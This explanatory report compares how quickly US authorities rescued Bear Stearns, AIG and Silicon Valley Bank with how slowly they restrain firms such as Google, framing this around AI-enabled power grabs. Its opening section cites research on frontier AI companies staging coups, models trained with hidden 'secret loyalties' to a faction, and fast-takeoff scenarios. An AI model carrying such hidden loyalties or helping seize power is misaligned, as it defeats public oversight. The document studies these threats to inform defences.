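# Why governments rescue firms in days but take years to restrain them, and which speed a corporate power grab would meet

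## What is being compared, and how to time it

AIG, a failing insurance group, told officials on 12 September 2008 how urgently it needed cash. Four days later, on the evening of 16 September, the US central bank announced a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion (Federal Reserve, 2008). The US government sued Google in October 2020 for illegally keeping a monopoly in internet search, and as of December 2026 the case is still on appeal.

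The AIG loan was a rescue, which here means state action that uses a loan, guarantee, purchase or arranged merger to keep a firm or its creditors (those it owes money to) from failing. The Google suit is an attempt at restraint, which means state action that stops, limits, punishes or breaks up a firm against its will.

This report uses "rescue" more broadly than some lawyers use "bailout". Casey and Posner (2015), in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, define a bailout as a government payment, loan or guarantee that lets a cash-starved private party pay its creditors when no statute gives it a right to the money. Their definition excludes deposit insurance, because banks pay for it and submit to regulation in return, and it also excludes a central bank's routine loans to its member banks. This report counts either as a rescue when it keeps a firm or its creditors from failing. The distinction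 still affects speed somewhat, because an insurance payout follows rules that legislators wrote years earlier, while officials have to settle the terms of a bailout during the emergency.

The difference between rescue and restraint matters to people who study AI-enabled power grabs, in which a firm's leaders or insiders try to gain control over a state or society by illegitimate means. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, puts the leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most capable models, among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI, alongside heads of state and military officials. It focuses on systems that outdo the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Most of its proposals are precautions, such as audits for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one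 person or faction. If the precautions fail, the state has to react to a firm that, unlike one seeking rescue, does not want its help.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Could a company overpower nations*, poses the problem for a fast "takeoff", a period in which AI abilities grow very quickly and one company may pull far ahead of the rest. A legal process that took seven years to restrain the firm would be useless then. One that could halt the firm within days might be good enough, even if litigation then took seven years. So it matters a great deal whether the delay comes before or after the firm is stopped.

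### Who acts

Central banks and finance ministries carry out most rescues. A central bank can create money and lend it, so it can act before a legislature meets. The Federal Reserve, which Casey and Posner call the major bailout agency in the United States, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The New York Reserve Bank needed the Board's permission to make the AIG loan, which it made under the emergency lending power in section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. In 2008 that section allowed loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances" to any person or company unable to get adequate credit elsewhere.

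A finance ministry (the Treasury, in the US) commits public money and generally needs the legislature's approval for large sums. According to *Litigating the Financial Crisis* (Zaring, 2014), the president and the Treasury secretary organised rescues of carmakers, money market funds and most of the country's large banks in 2008 and 2009, while Congress passed rescue and stimulus laws.

Bank supervisors work in both modes. To restrain banks, they inspect them and can order them to change their practices. When a bank fails, an official can also take it over and displace its owners and managers, which is called receivership. In the US, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually takes that role, and it also insures each depositor up to $250,000.

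Restraining firms involves different institutions from rescuing them. Competition authorities investigate firms that they suspect of abusing a monopoly, fixing prices or planning a harmful merger. In the United States, federal authorities share this work with the states. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Monopolist Google For Violating Antitrust Laws* lists eleven state attorneys general as fellow plaintiffs. The department cannot break up a company without persuading a judge. Prosecutors bring criminal charges or agree to a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they file a charge but drop it later if the firm meets certain conditions. After the 2008 crisis, as Zaring recounts, the stock market regulator, the banking regulators and several states also brought civil cases against financial firms.

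When a firm fights a restraint in court, a judge usually rules before the restraint binds it, whereas judges who review a rescue normally do so after the government has paid out the money. Zaring found that the US government did not have to defend its rescues in court during the crisis and faced little review afterwards, even though Congress had rejected the Bush administration's first bailout proposal partly because it did not provide for judicial review.

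### Four stages

Any of these bodies has to get through the same four stages: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, taking effect, and becoming final.

The noticing stage ends when an official body knows that something is wrong. A firm that is running out of money has every reason to alert officials itself, as AIG did, but one that is breaking the law has every reason to keep quiet. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) accuses Google of systematically destroying internal employee messages and training its staff not to create "bad" evidence. Some proposals about AI companies in effect address this stage. *Could a company overpower nations* proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would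 need to check compliance with both rules, which would give somebody outside the firm a reason to look.

Deciding ends with a vote, an order or the filing of a suit. The Fed's Board approved the AIG loan on the day it received the draft terms. The government sued Google after investigating for 16 months, according to *Remarks to the Press at the Announcement of US v. Google* (Okuliar, 2020). Okuliar, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, described the team as one of the largest in the division's recent history, so a staff shortage is not an obvious explanation for the investigation's length.

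An action takes effect when the firm's situation changes, such as when money arrives, a contract becomes unlawful or a manager loses control. A court ruling can come well before that. MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that the judge in the Google case ruled against the company in August 2024 and issued a remedies order in September 2025. The order requires Google to share some search data with competitors. Google asked the judge to suspend that requirement during its appeal. MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order* reports the government's reply that there was nothing to suspend yet because the data sharing would not start for many months. The two sides have continued to dispute the details. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the enforcers want measures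 beyond what the court had in mind.

An action becomes final when no court or agency can still undo it. Rescues have to reach this stage too. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued the government in 2011 over the ownership stake that came with the loan. A trial court held that the government had acquired its stake unlawfully, but awarded the shareholders nothing. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017, holding that any such claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). The suit ended on 26 March 2018, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

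### Time to effect and time to finality

The stages give two measurements, both starting at the first official alarm. Time to effect ends when the firm's situation changes, and time to finality ends when no court or agency can still undo the action. Both start on Friday, 12 September 2008 for AIG, when it made its urgent request, and in mid-2019 for Google, when the investigation began.

| | Time to effect | Time to finality |
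|---|---|---|
| AIG loan | 4 days | about 9½ years |
| Google search case | about 6½ years for a ban on exclusive contracts; longer for data sharing | not reached after about 7½ years |

The usual approach compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, or four days with seven and a half years and counting. It times the rescue until the money moved but the lawsuit until the last appeal. If both are timed to their final resolution, AIG's rescue took longer than the Google case has so far.

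The Google case may yet overtake it. Google filed its appeal in January 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) said the appeals court usually takes about a year from notice to decision. In October the court had still not set a date for oral argument, and both sides asked for one as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Once the appeals court rules, either side can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

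The gap hardly shrinks when both actions are timed to when they take effect. The court entered its judgment against Google on 5 December 2025, and even if the ban on exclusive contracts changed the company's situation that same day, the comparison is still four days against six and a half years. Confusing the two measures adds only about a year to the gap here, but it can add far more in other cases. A judge may grant a preliminary injunction, which binds a party while the court is still deciding the case, so the restraint can take effect near the start of a suit that lasts years. Timing that suit to its last appeal would make the restraint look slow, although the firm felt it almost at once. The left-hand column is therefore the relevant one for a power grab.

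The start date is the least certain part of both measurements. AIG's cash problems began in 2007, and officials had been urging it to find private money in the days and weeks before the loan, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018). If the count starts at their first warning, the response took some weeks instead of four days. The start date for Google is even less certain, since the Department of Justice describes more than a decade of monopolisation. Time to effect measures how fast officials react once they are alarmed and excludes the time they took to become alarmed. A supervisor who misses a problem for a year and then acts over a weekend therefore scores very well, and something close to that happened with Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

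### Missing failures and mixed cases

AIG expected to run out of money on 17 September 2008. If the loan had come on the 18th, AIG would be remembered as a bankruptcy, not as a slow rescue. A failing firm has a deadline, and if help comes too late, the case isn't counted as a rescue. Famous rescues are therefore quick almost by definition. The Department of Justice alludes to the uncounted cases when it explains that officials demanded a stake in AIG partly because it seemed unfair to save that firm and not "the thousands of other companies that went bankrupt". Most of those companies were presumably never candidates for a rescue, but they still count against the idea that governments rush to save firms in general. The record better supports the narrower claim that when a government does save a firm, it does so fast.

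Lawsuits have no such deadline, so a case that lasts ten years is still counted. If anything, slow cases are overrepresented, because people tend to remember the suits that a rich defendant fought to the end, while historians have little to write about when a firm settles early. Both distortions widen the apparent gap. A fair sample would include every firm that asked for help, even those that went under, and every investigation that officials opened, even those they dropped. Without such a sample, it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain.

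Some actions are also hard to classify as either rescue or restraint. The Federal Reserve's terms for AIG gave the government a 79.9 percent stake in the company and a veto over dividends, so the loan that paid AIG's creditors also cost its shareholders most of their stake. Zaring notes that the government rescued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giants of American mortgage finance, by taking them over. When a bank such as Silicon Valley Bank fails, the state may protect every depositor while the shareholders lose everything.

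In cases like these, it helps to ask whose situation changed and whether they had agreed to it. Eleven of AIG's twelve directors voted for the loan, and the Fed had no power to make them take it, so for the company it was a rescue. Starr, a shareholder, disputed that in court for about seven years. Receivership does not require anyone's agreement. It rescues depositors and restrains owners, and it can take effect overnight. This complicates the simple account that states are quick to help firms and slow to hurt them, because the same officials do both on the same day.

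## How a firm is rescued in a weekend

In early 2008 Bear Stearns, one of the largest securities firms in the United States, held about $399 billion in assets and financed many of them with loans it had to renew every day. These were repurchase agreements, or "repos", in which a firm hands over securities for cash and buys them back shortly afterwards. Most big securities firms borrowed this way, but it meant Bear could run out of cash overnight if its lenders lost confidence. They lost confidence in the second week of March, when some trading partners also stopped dealing with Bear and hedge funds withdrew cash from their accounts there.

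### Bear Stearns, 13 to 16 March 2008

According to the Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, Bear's managers told the Fed on the evening of Thursday 13 March that many lenders would refuse to renew their repos the next day. Unless the Fed lent to it, Bear would probably have to file for bankruptcy on Friday.

Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, heard the same news that evening on a conference call with the stock market regulator, the Treasury and the Fed's Board. Geithner (2008) recounts in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* that the New York Fed sent examiners to Bear's offices to look at its books, while Bear talked to JPMorgan Chase, the bank that settled its repo trades. At 5 a.m. on Friday the officials held another call and decided that, to gain time, the New York Fed would lend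 to JPMorgan until Monday and JPMorgan would pass the money on to Bear.

The Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion through JPMorgan and took Bear securities worth $13.8 billion as collateral. The loan was "non-recourse", so the Fed carried the risk. If Bear failed to repay, the Fed could keep the securities but could not pursue JPMorgan for any shortfall.

Even the vote was improvised, because emergency loans normally needed the approval of five governors and one governor was on his way back from Helsinki. Another clause of the Federal Reserve Act let the available governors act without him if they were unanimous and the matter could not wait. They approved the loan, and the Federal Reserve's (2008) press release about it was two sentences long.

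The loan did not calm anyone for long. Rating agencies downgraded Bear on Friday and more customers left. Other firms began preparing in case Bear was not open for business when Asian markets opened, so the deadline became Sunday night in New York. Several institutions considered buying all or part of Bear, but only JPMorgan would consider a binding offer, and on Sunday morning its executives told the New York Fed that they had become much more worried about the risks.

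The Fed responded by offering to finance the assets that worried JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve's (2008) minutes show that five governors met at 3:45 that afternoon, two of them by telephone, and authorised a non-recourse loan of up to $30 billion. The collateral was a pool of assets that Bear itself valued at about the same amount. At the same meeting, the governors exempted JPMorgan from some capital rules for 18 months and created a lending programme for all primary dealers, the firms that trade government securities directly with the New York Fed. Geithner recorded the preliminary agreement in a letter to JPMorgan's chief executive that evening. The parties finished the announcement just before Asian markets opened. JPMorgan would pay $2 a share, according to CFO magazine.

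Very little of this was final on Sunday night. The main thing that took effect at once was JPMorgan's guarantee of Bear's short-term debts. That was enough to let the details wait, because Bear's lenders needed to know on Monday morning that somebody would pay them. JPMorgan repaid the first loan that day, with nearly $4 million in interest, but the lawyers spent the week defining the pool of collateral and repairing flaws in the merger agreement. They struck the final deal early on 24 March. Bear's shareholders got a higher price, and JPMorgan agreed to bear the first $1 billion of losses on the pool. The Fed's share fell to $29 billion, which it lent to a company it had created to buy the assets (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

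### AIG, 12 to 16 September 2008

AIG's crisis took longer to build. The company had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on other people's debts, and it had to hand over cash as those debts lost value or if its own credit rating fell. It had also lent out securities for cash and put much of that cash into mortgage investments. The borrowers could return the securities and demand their money within days, while the investments would take years to pay out.

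GAO's *Financial Crisis*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, reconstructs the months before the loan. On 29 July AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked Geithner for access to the Fed's regular lending to banks. Geithner thought granting it would set off the panic AIG wanted to avoid. Willumstad tried again six weeks later, on 9 September, asking to become a primary dealer, and says he never got an answer. Geithner's explanation is that the Fed did not regulate AIG, and that he did not see inside information pointing to a "potentially fatal" shortage until Friday 12 September.

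That day AIG said it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion, according to the appeal ruling on the loan, *Starr International Company v. United States* (Prost, 2017). On Saturday morning its executives asked how to get an emergency loan under section 13(3). Fed officials told them not to be optimistic. They worried that a loan would send a bad signal to markets and weaken AIG's search for private money. One official told staff by email to avoid any impression that the Fed was taking responsibility for the company.

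The search for private financing went badly. At least 14 investors, banks and advisers took part over the weekend, and GAO found that they identified at least $30 billion in possible financing. By Sunday, estimates of AIG's need ranged from $35 billion to $124 billion. AIG's board turned down one $30 billion proposal, which assumed that the Fed would provide $20 billion of the money. Two would-be investors told GAO that a deal of this kind usually takes at least four weeks.

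Lehman Brothers, an investment bank larger than Bear, filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. Late that morning Geithner asked two banks to organise a $75 billion private loan to AIG, with $5 billion each from 15 institutions, and said that government help was not an option. Rating agencies then downgraded AIG, so it needed $20 billion more. Late in the day Geithner told the bankers that the Fed might provide $40 billion if they found the rest, but they could not find it.

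On Tuesday morning Geithner, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury secretary Henry Paulson agreed by telephone that the Fed should lend, and the Board approved the loan. AIG nearly ran out of money before it could accept, but a state insurance regulator reluctantly let it take $5 billion from its life insurance companies, enough to keep it going for several more hours.

AIG's directors had already scheduled a meeting for 5 p.m. to discuss bankruptcy. They disliked the Fed's terms, and during the meeting AIG executives called the New York Fed to negotiate. The call lasted ten minutes. Fed officials said that the terms were not negotiable, that AIG was free to refuse, and that it had to answer by 8 p.m. so the money could arrive before it defaulted the next day. The directors accepted.

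The loan was a two-year credit line secured by AIG's assets. The trial ruling on the loan, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2015), puts the interest rate at 12 percent, when other troubled firms were paying the Fed 3.25 to 3.5 percent. Willumstad lost his job, and a chief executive chosen by the government took over two days later. As with Bear, the full contract came later, on 22 September. The New York Fed drafted it so that officials could restructure the aid without asking AIG again.

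The first loan was not enough. AIG had used almost half of it by 25 September, and the Fed and the Treasury eventually made $182.3 billion available. AIG paid off the original credit line by January 2011. Insurance Journal's *Timeline of U.S. Government's Rescue, Sale of AIG* (2012) dates the repayment of the New York Fed's last rescue loans to June 2012.

### Section 13(3), before and after 2010

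Both rescues relied on section 13(3), a power the Fed had not used for more than 70 years. In 2008 it allowed a loan only in an emergency and only to a borrower that could not get adequate credit elsewhere. The borrower had to secure the loan "to the satisfaction of" the Reserve Bank, and five governors had to vote for it unless an exception applied, as it did for Bear.

The rule on security left a lot to the lender's judgement. One of the investment banks that tried to arrange the private loan told GAO that AIG needed more than the value of any security it could offer. The New York Fed lent AIG $85 billion a day after that attempt and considered itself fully secured. Both views may have been sincere, since a lender that can wait years for its money can accept assets that a frightened bank cannot. But the law did not require anybody outside the Fed to check the valuation. The Fed also did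 not need permission from Congress, a court or even the Treasury, although it sought the Treasury secretary's support both times.

Congress narrowed the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed can now make these loans only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility", and it may not design one to help a single company avoid bankruptcy or to take assets off a single company's books. Those rules would have ruled out the AIG loan and the $29 billion Bear loan. Insolvent firms cannot borrow, and the collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme beforehand. A 2015 Fed rule added that at least five firms must be eligible.

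These changes limit whom the Fed can save more than how quickly it can act. The governors approved the programme for primary dealers at the same Sunday meeting as the Bear loan. It was open to a whole class of firms, so the Fed could set up a new version in March 2020 under the amended law. Getting the Treasury secretary's approval need not take long either, since Paulson was already on the telephone in 2008. Officials can also act fast without the Fed's emergency lending power, as they did in 2023 when they used a different power to guarantee every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank over a weekend.

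### What made the speed possible

The Fed could rescue AIG quickly because it already had both the legal authority and the money. GAO reports that Fed officials considered asking the Treasury or New York's insurance regulator to provide the money, but the Treasury had no authority to do it and the regulator had no funds. The Treasury did invest $40 billion in AIG in November, two months after the Fed acted, but Congress first had to pass a law funding financial rescues.

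Very few people had to agree. Fewer than five governors approved the first Bear loan, and three men made the AIG decision on a call before the Board voted. Fed officials told GAO that events moved too fast for staff to finish a written recommendation on whether to lend to AIG. The governors therefore approved the largest loan ever made under section 13(3) without the document that would normally set out the case against it.

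Consent probably saved the most time. Because AIG's directors accepted the terms, the Fed did not have to prove that the company had done anything wrong, give it notice or wait for a hearing. AIG's shareholders did not vote on the loan either, and Wheeler found that the government had deliberately arranged to avoid a vote. Wheeler thought that AIG was at the government's mercy, while a New York judge in a parallel case wrote that a choice between a rock and a hard place is "still a choice". This disagreement makes little difference to speed, because even consent given under pressure removes the need for a legal process.

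The deadline mattered because it made everyone settle for less information than they wanted. JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns after a weekend's inspection, and the Fed accepted Bear's own figures for the collateral. But a deadline only forces a decision, which can be to refuse a rescue.

That is what happened to Lehman. It faced the same Sunday-night deadline, its managers wanted to be saved, and the same officials had the same power to lend and create money. One thing it lacked was a buyer who could sign in time. Barclays, a British bank, was interested, but British regulators would not let it guarantee Lehman's debts without a shareholder vote, which it could not hold over a weekend. JPMorgan had provided that guarantee for Bear. But a buyer cannot be essential, because AIG had none and the Fed lent to it directly.

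The Fed's leaders have always said that they had no legal authority to lend Lehman the money it needed because it did not have enough good collateral. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent four years studying the records. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, he argues that the Fed did have the authority to save Lehman, and that a perceived lack of authority was not why it held back. His evidence comes largely from a public inquiry and a bankruptcy examiner, both of which could compel people to hand over documents.

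Ball (2018), in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, finds that officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before it failed but hardly mentioned collateral or legal authority. They gave these as reasons for not lending only after the bankruptcy. Ball thinks that Paulson made the decision not to rescue Lehman, although he had no legal power over the Fed's loans, and that political hostility to rescues influenced him. In a passage quoted in niepelt.ch's *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?*, Ball adds that officials did not fully foresee the damage.

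Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* praises Ball's research but doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. Ball's case seems stronger on why officials held back than on whether Lehman could have repaid. Records can show what people discussed, but Lehman's solvency depended on what its assets were worth during a panic, which nobody knew with much confidence. But the Fed could be flexible about collateral when it wanted to be. Federal Reserve minutes show that the Board widened its programme for primary dealers to accept any collateral that the two main repo clearing banks had accepted as of 12 September.

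AIG is a clearer test than Lehman because the Fed changed its answer to the same company. On Saturday officials told AIG not to expect a loan, and on Tuesday they offered it $85 billion. The law was the same and AIG's finances were worse, but officials had become more afraid of the consequences of letting it fail. A New York Fed analysis from before Lehman's bankruptcy had concluded that AIG was not important to the financial system as a whole. Officials told GAO that they would have reassessed the danger of an AIG bankruptcy if Lehman had survived. A former senior AIG executive believed that the company would have got nothing if its crisis had come before Lehman's.

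The Fed could act within days because it had the legal power, the money, a small group of decision-makers, the firm's consent and a deadline. It chose to act once its leaders feared a firm's failure more than a rescue.

### Starr International v. United States

Maurice Greenberg, AIG's chief executive until 2005, controlled Starr International, the large shareholder that challenged the rescue. Starr filed two suits in 2011, more than three years after the loan. One accused the New York Fed of breaching its duties to shareholders. A court in New York dismissed it in 2012, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2014.

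The other suit, against the United States, went to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. Starr sought more than $40 billion, arguing that the government's 79.9 percent stake was either a "taking" or an "illegal exaction". A taking is a lawful seizure of property for which the Constitution requires compensation. In an illegal exaction, the government has no authority to take the property. Starr could therefore win on only one of the two theories.

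Starr also tried to sue on AIG's behalf, but AIG's directors refused to pursue the claim and the court dismissed it in 2013. Nearly 275,000 shareholders joined the rest of the suit. The trial took 37 days in the autumn of 2014, and Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner testified.

Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the stake was an illegal exaction. He held that Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend at interest, but not to demand ownership of the borrower or run its business. AIG's consent was no defence, because a firm cannot give the government a power that Congress has withheld. The day after the Board approved the loan, a lawyer at the New York Fed's outside law firm had written that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", and asked who would challenge it.

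Starr still received no damages. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would almost certainly have been worthless, so Wheeler found that the shareholders had lost nothing by keeping a fifth of a company that survived. He put the government's profit at $22.7 billion, but Starr had not based its claim on that profit. Wheeler was uneasy about the result because, if saving a firm from bankruptcy always reduces the damages to zero, the government can attach almost any terms to an emergency loan and owe shareholders nothing.

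Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* called this the first time a court had decisively rebuked one of the government's responses to the crisis, though it predicted little practical effect. The appeals court overturned the ruling less than two years later, in May 2017, finding that Starr had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim. Prost's opinion based this on who suffered the harm and who would receive any compensation. When a company issues new shares too cheaply, the company suffers the loss and each shareholder's stake shrinks in proportion. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, which had already decided not to sue.

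The court threw out Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether he was right. One of the three judges would have held that section 13(3) did not forbid the stake, but the other two did not address the question. WLF (2017), a legal advocacy group, urged the Supreme Court to let shareholders bring such claims, and the Department of Justice opposed a hearing. The Supreme Court declined the case, which ended the litigation without a binding answer on whether the law had allowed the Fed to take most of AIG.

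Probably no one could have stopped the loan. AIG had agreed to it, and its creditors were getting paid. Its shareholders were the obvious opponents, but their claim turned out to belong to AIG. Taxpayers would have struggled to sue because federal courts generally reject complaints about an injury that the whole public shares. At the trial, a government lawyer asked one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers whether disclosing a stock exchange rule would have shown shareholders how to get an injunction. The outside lawyer said no, because they had no grounds for one.

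The rescue took nine and a half years to become final, and roughly a third of that time passed before Starr sued. By then AIG had repaid the original loan. Starr sought money, so even a complete victory would have changed who paid for the rescue but not undone it. A firm that the government is trying to restrain is in a much stronger position. It is plainly the injured party, so it can sue in its own name, and it can ask a judge to block the action before it takes effect.

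## Silicon Valley Bank: slow supervision, then a weekend rescue

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) never fought its supervisors in court. The supervisors noted its main weaknesses four years before it failed, but still had not made it fix them when depositors fled in March 2023. Officials then closed the bank within a day and guaranteed all its deposits over the weekend. The firm, the laws and most of the agencies were the same throughout, so SVB is closer to a controlled comparison of the two speeds than AIG and Google are.

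SVB served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised, and by the end of 2022 about 94 percent of its deposits had no federal insurance. SVB had put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. These bonds lose market value when interest rates rise, as they did sharply in 2022. A bank can wait for the bonds to pay out in full unless its depositors want their money back first. SVB was exposed both to interest rates and to a shortage of cash, or "liquidity". By the end of 2022 it had paper losses of $15.2 billion on the bonds it meant to keep, against capital of $15.5 billion.

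### Four years of findings

The San Francisco Fed and California's bank regulator supervised SVB together. When examiners see a problem, they can issue a "finding", a formal notice that the bank must fix it. They also rate banks from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), overall and on components such as management, liquidity and sensitivity to interest rates.

The Fed published a review of its own conduct in April 2023. One chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was SVB's parent company), traces both weaknesses to a ratings letter of March 2019. Examiners issued a finding about liquidity that month but still gave SVB's liquidity the top rating because they thought the bank had ample sources of cash, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Fed's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

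In 2021 SVB passed $100 billion in assets and moved into the Fed's programme for large banks, where a bigger and more experienced team took over. In November 2021 the team issued six findings from its first liquidity examination. SVB's stress test, which estimates how much cash a bank would need in a crisis, relied on unsuitable assumptions about depositors, and its plan for raising emergency cash was unrealistic. SVB built a new test and repeatedly failed it. At the end of August 2022 it was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need to survive 30 days of stress. In October its managers changed some assumptions, which cut the modelled need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it in 2023.

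Supervisors paid less attention to interest rates. Examiners saw in 2020, 2021 and 2022 that SVB was breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk, but they responded only with advice and spoken remarks. In 2022 the new supervisory team considered a full examination of that risk, then postponed it to late 2023. The team issued a formal finding only in November 2022, after SVB admitted that higher rates were reducing its income, contrary to its model's forecast of an increase.

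| Weakness | First noted | Main formal findings | Rating cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 2018 | May 2022 | August 2022, from 2 to 3 |
| Liquidity | March 2019 | November 2021 | August 2022, from 1 to 2 (still satisfactory) |
| Interest rates | March 2019 | November 2022 | planned for early 2023, never issued |

SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. Supervisors were less alert to the danger than that number suggests. In the Federal Reserve's list, six findings concern liquidity and only one concerns interest rates, while at least a dozen concern computer systems and data.

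The August 2022 downgrades were the first for SVB or its parent since at least 2017, and they could have come sooner. In late 2021 the new team considered giving the parent a failing grade for governance. Supervisors and Board staff decided they could not yet justify it, partly because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier, so they put off the ratings by six months to gather more evidence.

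The Fed did impose one restraint quickly. In September 2022 it restricted the parent's expansion into some financial businesses, but this did not address the bonds or the deposits. Supervisors also began work on a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement document in which a bank agrees to correct its problems. More than seven months after they started, it was still a draft awaiting another review by California's regulator.

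Even a memorandum issued promptly might have achieved little. The Federal Reserve's draft *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) calls mainly for six written plans from SVB, each due within 90 days, and lets supervisors extend the deadlines. It has no section on interest rates. If SVB had signed it on the day of the downgrade, the plans would have been due in mid-November 2022, and the bank would then have needed supervisors' approval before carrying them out.

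Supervisors had stronger options. SVB's cash shortfall in mid-2022 apparently broke a Fed rule, and the review concludes that they could have ordered the bank to raise more cash immediately. They could also have sought an enforcement action that limited SVB's risk-taking while it repaired its controls.

### Why supervisors waited

The Fed's supervisors had plenty of warning. In June 2022 a Fed surveillance team listed SVB's parent among the companies with the largest paper losses on bonds and put it on a watch list. In February 2023 staff used SVB as an example in a presentation to the Fed's governors, reporting that its paper losses in the third quarter of 2022 equaled 110 percent of its capital. But the Fed's inspector general found that the team responsible for SVB did not shift its attention to those losses.

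The review blames much of the delay on a search for consensus. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. The same staff graded the San Francisco Fed's work, which gave its supervisors a reason to defer to them. The memorandum needed input from the San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervisors, the Board's lawyers and California, and they also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. Board staff still rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "strong" for 2022.

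Supervisors also felt that they needed what the Federal Reserve calls "ironclad assessments" of existing problems before they could act on future risks. SVB was profitable in 2021, so its weak controls had not yet cost it much. That made a downgrade harder to justify, even though downgrades are meant to get a bank to act before it loses money.

The review's most disputed explanation is a shift towards lighter supervision after 2018. That year Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter standards, and the Fed raised its own threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The review estimates that this delayed tougher supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, though the pandemic accounts for some of the drop. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to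 reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it.

The banking commentator bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, finds the claim about pressure hard to test because the Fed did not publish its interviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether supervisors felt constrained or simply made a mistake. Bankregblog also questions what baseline the claim uses, since the Fed had found similar faults in its supervision long before 2018. In 2011 the Fed's inspector general reviewed 35 bank failures and found that examiners had often spotted the main risks but acted too late to save the bank.

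The review's best example of the pressure is also open to doubt. In February 2021 supervisors told SVB that they were pursuing an enforcement action over its computer systems, then dropped it. The review says staff believed that policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve OIG gives more mundane reasons. Because of SVB's size, the Board's lawyers would have had to review the document, and officials debated whether problems with computer systems justified a lower management rating. They decided to monitor the bank's progress instead. Both accounts could be true, but only the review's version supports the idea that the culture had changed.

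American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects that the Fed blames the 2018 reform rather than inflation and its own interest-rate rises. Those rises help explain why SVB lost money, but not why supervisors who could see the losses did so little about them. ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) points out that the review itself admitted stricter requirements might not have saved SVB. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervisors already had considerable powers and needed to direct them at the core risks.

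The lighter policy probably made an old habit worse. There is good evidence that the higher threshold delayed closer supervision, because the dates are on record. The evidence for the change in culture is weaker, because it comes largely from staff explaining their own inaction after the bank had failed. The Fed also wrote the review in less than seven weeks and, as the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges, with the benefit of hindsight.

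### The run and the rescue, 8 to 12 March 2023

On Wednesday 8 March SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The announcement frightened SVB's customers, many of whom knew each other and shared their worries on social media. On Thursday they withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits, and they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in the 2008 run on Washington Mutual.

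SVB still owned many bonds it might have borrowed against. But it had pledged little collateral to the Fed's regular lending programme for banks, had not tested whether it could borrow there, and could not transfer its bonds to the Fed quickly enough. Sixteen months earlier, examiners had criticised the bank for poorly testing its emergency funding plan.

On Friday 10 March, California's regulator took possession of the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The law allows officials to seize a failing bank without first giving its owners a hearing. The FDIC created a new bank that day to protect insured depositors, according to the American Bankers Association's list of announcements. This did little to reassure start-ups whose deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit by millions of dollars.

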